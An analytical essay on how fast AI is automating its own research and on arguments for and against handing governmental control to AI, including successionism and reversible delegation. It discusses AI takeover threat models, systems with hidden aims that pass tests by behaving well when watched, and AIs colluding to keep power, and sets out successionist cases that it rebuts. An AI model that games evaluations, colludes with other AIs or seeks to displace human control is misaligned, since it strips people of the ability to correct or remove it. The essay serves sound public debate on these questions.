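In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude had led.

The share is rising very fast. If it followed the S-shaped curve that often describes the spread of a technology, it would pass 90 per cent in February 2027. But two data points are too few to establish that curve, and the remaining work may be the hardest to automate. Even if Claude did its 26 per cent instantly, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law.

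Much larger effects would require a feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own improvement. A September 2026 paper by Cunningham and colleagues is about whether such a loop sustains itself. That depends on whether AI researchers improve faster than the remaining problems get harder. Suppose AI does all the research and takes 12 months to double its own speed. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much work as the last, the next takes nine months, the one after that takes less than seven, and progress keeps accelerating. If each needs three times as much work, the next takes 18 months, the one after that takes 27, and progress keeps slowing. Experiments also need computing power, which faster thinking does not supply, so the loop could stall even in the first case.

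Dario Amodei warns that recursive self-improvement could outpace people's ability to understand, supervise or control it, according to CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines*. He does not expect Claude to be able to build successive models safely without meaningful human supervision.

Several people close to the technology have made predictions about the next year. Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that there was a reasonable chance of AI systems within a year that humans could hardly compete with or control. Patel summarised his view as a one-in-three chance, if nobody slows down, of a superintelligence strong enough to overthrow the government. Alexandr Wang wrote, according to TheWrap, that what humanity does over the next year will have great consequences. This is a weaker claim because it is about when choices matter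 rather than when control ends. Mowshowitz thinks AIs capable of overthrowing governments might arrive within a year, but also might not.

Other experts expect much slower progress. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reported that the median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. To qualify, the AI had to beat nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Christiano's scenario requires less, since it could begin with AI that was brilliant at research and hacking but mediocre at much else. This difference probably does not explain the whole gap between the forecasts, because few people who expect general intelligence around 2050 would give one-in-three odds of an uncontrollable superintelligence by the end of 2027.

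Neither group has given much reason to trust its dates. The institute itself says recent test results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. In Katja Grace's 2022 survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. In her 2023 survey, that date moved up to 2047. Christiano's figure is a judgment about something that has never happened. But a government deciding when to prepare a shutdown needs to know when it might plausibly first need one, and a one-in-ten chance within two years would justify starting now.

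### What can wait and what cannot

With so little time, today's voters may want to put off hard questions, such as how to share the wealth of the 2050s or what rights machines should have. If AI will soon be far better than any philosopher or economist, they could wait for its advice.

The philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse (2025) examine this argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They think AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less. Governments would then face, in rapid succession, new weapons, AI-run autocracies, claims to resources in space and machines that might deserve moral consideration. They accept that people can leave many, but not all, of these questions to later AI advisers.

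One reason is that some problems may arrive before the AI advisers that could help with them. AI good enough to help design a weapon might come a year before AI wise enough to help negotiate a treaty about it. Another is that agreements are easier to reach before anyone knows who will win. In 1967, when neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could be sure of reaching the Moon first, they signed a treaty under which no country could claim it. A country that already had a superintelligence would have much less reason to promise to share its benefits.

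Decisions about who has power are the hardest to postpone. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026) estimates a 23 per cent chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably obeys whoever controls it. Most of that risk involves a head of government. The two most likely routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and an elected leader teaming up with a leading AI company. Company leaders acting alone account for only about 8 percentage points, mainly because their own governments could see the danger and stop them. The figures are largely gut estimates, but the comparison between the routes is plausible.

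Voting rights for AI could also cause lock-in. If the law gave every AI system a vote, a company could create a million new voters in an afternoon, and people could then repeal the law only with the AI systems' agreement. Refusing them the vote for ten years would be easier to correct, though it might seriously wrong any that were conscious. By contrast, people can safely leave the deepest questions of ethics open for a century, as long as they keep the power to act on the answer.

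Delaying a decision has consequences too, however. If a government postpones deciding whom its military robots should obey, the army will still buy robots, and they will obey someone even though the government hasn't decided who that should be. Asking an AI for advice is also different from giving it authority. A parliament that asks an AI what to do about poverty has delegated only the thinking and can still reject the answer. If it also gives the AI the power to carry out the answer, it has begun to hand over control.

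### Five versions of handover

In *Against Against Handover* (October 2026), Scott Alexander defends some forms of handover. "Handoverists" put human interests first but think aligned AI in positions of control might serve those interests best. Alexander finds this view plausible and describes five versions of it, from weakest to strongest. He distinguishes it from successionism, the view that AI should replace humanity or override its interests, which he considers very bad.

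The first, "Kemalist AI", would change daily life least. Alexander means it to prevent coups by people who command obedient machines. Requiring several officials to approve every military order would not be enough, because those officials could seize power together. He therefore wants robot soldiers to be loyal to democracy instead of to any person. He admits this already hands over control, and more finally than today's reliance on human soldiers does.

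If nonplus is roughly right about the danger from human rulers, this is a serious argument. But soldiers who are loyal to a constitution have to decide what it requires, and nobody can easily overrule them when they get it wrong. The Turkish army, which long regarded itself as the guardian of Kemal Atatürk's republic, forced out four elected governments between 1960 and 1997.

In the second version, "President Claude", voters amend the constitution so that an AI can run for president. Alexander imagines a candidate that cannot lie, has no desires of its own, takes advice humbly, and agrees with the voter more than any human candidate does. He thinks many people would reject it by assuming it must have a hidden flaw, and asks them to consider the case in which it doesn't.

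The third, the "Parliament of Angels", gives every citizen an AI representative. Citizens could train their representatives by writing essays, filling in a questionnaire, or naming a favourite commentator and listing their disagreements. Each AI would vote as its citizen would if they had more intelligence, better information and thousands of hours to negotiate, and the citizen could always overrule it. The parliament resembles coherent extrapolated volition with a separate machine for each person. It would leave humans more control than a single AI president would, but a fault in one company's training method could affect millions of representatives at once.

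*AI: 'Handoverism'. Who Wants to Hand AI the Keys?* (Parekh, 2026) lists "Night Watchman" and "God" as the fourth and fifth versions. In political philosophy, a night-watchman state protects people from violence, theft and fraud and otherwise leaves them alone. An AI in that role would need overwhelming force but would use it for very little. The "God" version has no such limit. If people had built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, Alexander would ask it to arrange the world as it saw fit.

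He argues that the state is a service provider. People want it to supply order, coordination and help for the poor, and they will happily let robots collect the rubbish if robots do it better. He thinks insisting on a human ruler is like a nationalist insisting on a ruler from his own ethnic group.

The comparison works well for the first three versions, but badly for the fifth. It relies on customers being able to dismiss a rubbish collector who takes their furniture, and nobody could dismiss a godlike AI. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Karl Popper argued that asking who should rule is less important than asking how to limit the damage that bad rulers can do. Fair elections every four years might limit the damage an AI president could do, but an AI with unlimited power would step down only if it chose to.

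### Consent and self-government

*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026), a reply by the biologist and writer Ruxandra Teslo, describes a worker at one of the big AI companies who told her that rule by a benevolent AI is not his preferred outcome, but that he sees no alternative once superintelligence exists. He still thinks it much better than everyone dying. Parekh reports that Teslo estimates 30 to 40 per cent of people in AI safety outside the companies hold some version of this view, and a higher share of people in core roles inside them. Teslo had lived in San Francisco for three weeks when she published her reply, so this is one newcomer's impression, but it suggests that others share Alexander's view.

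Teslo objects that nobody has explained how most of humanity would give its consent, or what democracy would mean once an AI directed the future. People might live in comfort without being of any use to one another. She also asks how anyone could tell whether an AI was benevolent.

Alexander's second version partly answers her point about consent, because voters would have to amend the constitution and then elect the AI. But an American amendment needs only American approval, and a superintelligence in the White House would also affect people in other countries. Nor can voters consent for later generations, who would have no choice of ruler if nobody could remove the AI.

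Dean Ball, who works for OpenAI, makes the fullest case for self-government in *The Silent Consensus*, based on a lecture at Harvard. OpenAI published the essay on its website with a note that the views are his own. He describes a consensus that people will inevitably lose their place as the world's leading actors, or at least that nobody can convincingly describe a future in which they keep it. In his account, this happens through gradual disempowerment. Ball concedes that no single "we" controls the world today, but argues that no other species seriously competes with humans for control of the world's resources.

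Ball gives two reasons for keeping things that way. The first is that people built civilisation and have a right to continue it. This gives them a strong claim to a share in its future, but it doesn't show that they should have the last word on everything, and Ball accepts that machines that have read nearly all of the written record are also heirs in some sense. His second reason is better. A citizen does not lose his standing just because his neighbour has better judgment, and we don't let a man take his cousin's money even if he would manage it more wisely. Greater intelligence does not by itself give anyone a right to rule, however large the gap.

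Alexander could reply that competent government saves lives, and he does say we should mourn the people whom bad politicians have let down. Someone who would accept a thousand avoidable deaths to preserve self-government might not accept a hundred million. Most people probably value both good government and self-government, so it matters how much better the AI would govern and whether people could change their minds.

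Wang also rejects handing over control and wants technology that gives all humans "greater agency and empowerment". But he finds it hard to imagine people keeping control over unconstrained recursive self-improvement, or over a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. If he is right on both points, companies should not build such a system, at least until someone finds a way to control it. In his statement, as TheWrap reports it, he asks the industry to change course but sets no limit on what it builds. Ball similarly admits that it is hard to describe how people would stay in control alongside vastly superhuman machines.

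On 25 November, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported in Axios that executives at other companies were opposing a view common inside Anthropic. According to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, Axios's sources said that some employees associated with Amodei believe people will and should safely hand over authority to AI. An old Anthropic slide disclosed in a lawsuit described a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

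Amodei rejected as absurd the idea that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He said the case against autocracy applies word for word to government by AI. He also complained that critics confuse governing with automating tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug (NDTV Profit, *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*).

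The distinction is sound, but it may not hold in practice. A minister who approves 400 AI recommendations in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. Legally, he would govern and the AI would only draft, but he could not understand most of what he signed. People could gradually lose power in this way even if Amodei is entirely sincere.

*Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, published in the newsletter Obsolete, objects, as Häggström does, that no electorate has decided whether to build the technology. Anthropic once worked with about 1,000 Americans on the principles for Claude, but the company chose the questions and decided what to do with the answers. Amodei wants democratic governments to share in overseeing AI. But his company has already decided for people that they will have the technology, and until governments share that oversight, his defence of self-government describes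 only how he thinks people should use it.

Commercial motives may explain part of the argument. Meta and OpenAI compete with Anthropic, and Yeni Şafak reports that rivals privately worry that talk of ceding control will increase political opposition to AI. Amodei accused other companies of talking about human agency while selling ever more automation. His accusation may be fair, but commercial motives don't make the objections about consent any weaker.

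### Whether anyone could prove an AI benevolent

Alexander's strongest versions all depend on people first establishing that the AI is aligned. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a system has hidden aims, and that tests catch nine out of ten such systems while passing every good one. A system that passes then has a 2 in 82 chance of having hidden aims, or about 2.4 per cent. But if systems with hidden aims can recognise the tests and behave well during them, they will all pass, and the chance will still be 20 per cent.

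People also trust human leaders without proof of their aims. Voters, for example, give presidents control of nuclear weapons. If an AI guardian had a 2.4 per cent chance of having hidden aims, and human rulers had a 23 per cent chance of creating a permanent oligarchy, the guardian might be the safer choice.

The comparison favours the AI less than it seems to. The 23 per cent assumes that someone has already solved alignment, so the two figures apply to different situations. Human rulers also grow old, need helpers who can refuse, and belong to a species with thousands of years of recorded behaviour. A 2.4 per cent risk may be tolerable for a president whom people can remove after four years, but it is much worse for a permanent ruler, because no later generation can correct the mistake.

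In *AI 2040*, which Teslo considers the most concrete account of handover, Kokotajlo's team proposes building trust more slowly. The report's Plan A would spread the transfer of control over a five-year halt in development, giving people years to study systems that were no longer changing.

Five years without a betrayal would still be limited evidence. When statisticians see no failures in a series of independent trials, they assume that the true risk per trial could easily be as high as three divided by the number of trials. Counting each month as one trial, sixty months without a betrayal are compatible with a risk of up to 5 per cent a month. Testing thousands of systems separately would narrow the range, unless the systems were near copies of one another. All these trials would also take place while people could still punish betrayal, so they would not show how the systems would behave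 once people no longer could.

Plan A is therefore much better than a single leap, mainly because people might discover a fault while they could still act on it. Even under Plan A, though, the machines would at some stage have enough power to stop people from taking it back, and people would have to rely on evidence from before that point.

### Letting AI replace us

Successionists don't think AI has to serve people at all. The roboticist Hans Moravec called future robots humanity's "mind children" in his 1988 book of that name. He expected them to work for us for a time and then seek their own fortunes, while people, like aged parents, quietly faded away. He saw this as inheritance because the robots would carry on our culture without our bodies.

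Richard Sutton, who shared computing's Turing Award for his work on how machines learn from reward, puts more weight on the inevitability of AI succeeding humans. He argues that humanity has no unified view or government that could prevent it, that researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works and will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain power over time. He therefore thinks people should prepare for succession instead of resisting it, and can choose to take pride in what they have created.

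Sutton's last step is the weakest. AI might gain power because people handed it over badly, which would be a reason to act differently. Even if succession were certain, it could come in 50 years or 5,000, and today's children might not live out their lives if it came in 50. An inevitable event can also be bad and worth delaying, which is why doctors treat patients even though everyone eventually dies.

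The more recent essay "The Silicon Man", by Ginevra Lily Davis, presents succession by AI as humanity's purpose. Teslo quotes her as writing that "man evolved to mine the silicon" and calling humans an intermediary step, like the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main one. Elon Musk has used the same comparison and called the spread of superintelligence to the stars a success for humanity. But evolution doesn't aim at anything. Our ancestors survived because they found food and raised children, and their descendants' ability to mine silicon doesn't show that people exist to do it.

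A better argument for succession does not depend on purpose or inevitability. If a machine could be happier, kinder and wiser than any human, it seems arbitrary to value it less because it is made of silicon. Most people would condemn someone who treated a conscious alien as worthless. On this view, a future full of such minds could be better than one full of people.

This may be right about the value of the machines, but only if they are conscious, and nobody knows how to establish that. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagined a civilisation of economic and technological marvels with nobody to enjoy them, and called it a "Disneyland without children". If successionists are wrong about consciousness, they would give up everything of value for nothing, and nobody would be left to notice the mistake.

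The value of new minds also doesn't justify getting rid of the old ones. Parents are usually glad if their children surpass them, but they don't think the children may kill them and take their house. The galaxy contains at least 100 billion stars, so machines that left one to humanity would give up a tiny fraction of what they could have. A successionist who cares about total value would have to explain why that fraction is worth eight billion lives. This objection doesn't apply to someone who merely hopes that AI will one day flourish beside people, or long after them.

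### Whether delegation can stay reversible

People could delegate a great deal to AI on condition that they can take it back, rather than keep every decision or hand over control permanently. This is attractive because it lets them correct mistakes in either direction, by extending the arrangement if the machines govern well or ending it if they govern badly.

Such arrangements can last a long time. In an emergency, the Roman republic could give a dictator nearly unlimited authority for up to six months. For about three centuries, dictators gave up their power when they were supposed to. The system broke down when generals had armies more loyal to them than to the state, because the people who were supposed to enforce the law no longer could. Sulla became dictator without a time limit after marching on Rome, and Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC.

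Someone outside an AI system must likewise be able to enforce its removal. This is fairly easy if the system schedules trains but very hard if it commands the army. Naam would like people to use competing developers' AIs to check each other. A rival's AI might refuse to help a system that tried to keep its power. But AIs trained on similar data could share a fault, or find that they had more to gain by cooperating with each other than with us.

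People must also still be able to do the work. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France airliner over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched itself off. The pilots had full legal control of the aircraft throughout, but they had little practice at flying by hand at high altitude. They stalled the plane, and all 228 people on board died. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, gives a harmless example. A friend of his prompted Claude for a couple of days and set a world record for a computer-assisted speedrun of a Pokémon game, though he had never tried to speedrun it himself and lacked the years of practice he would need to beat the record alone.

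Keeping those abilities costs money. A firm that trains people to take over from its machines, and lets them practise, may grow by 25 per cent a year while a rival that does neither grows by 30 per cent. After ten years the rival will be nearly 50 per cent larger. A law could make every firm in a country bear the same cost, as aviation rules make all airlines train their pilots. Countries would need an agreement like those that might slow AI down, and they would be just as tempted to cheat on it.

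Reversible delegation therefore looks workable for systems that people could defeat if necessary, as long as rules keep competition from weakening the safeguards. It does not look stable for a superintelligence, because people could take power back from a machine much more capable than they are only if it let them. They would be relying on its aims just as they would in a full handover. If they are not ready to do that, the remaining choice is to delay building such a machine, which Alexander would also prefer if the world could agree on it.

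A government could test how much it depends on AI by switching its AI systems off for a day each year and running its offices, hospitals and power grid without them. The first test would probably be expensive and embarrassing. If officials began to cancel the tests because too much would break, the public would learn that the government could no longer take back the work it had given to AI, perhaps while there was still time to rebuild the skills people had lost.
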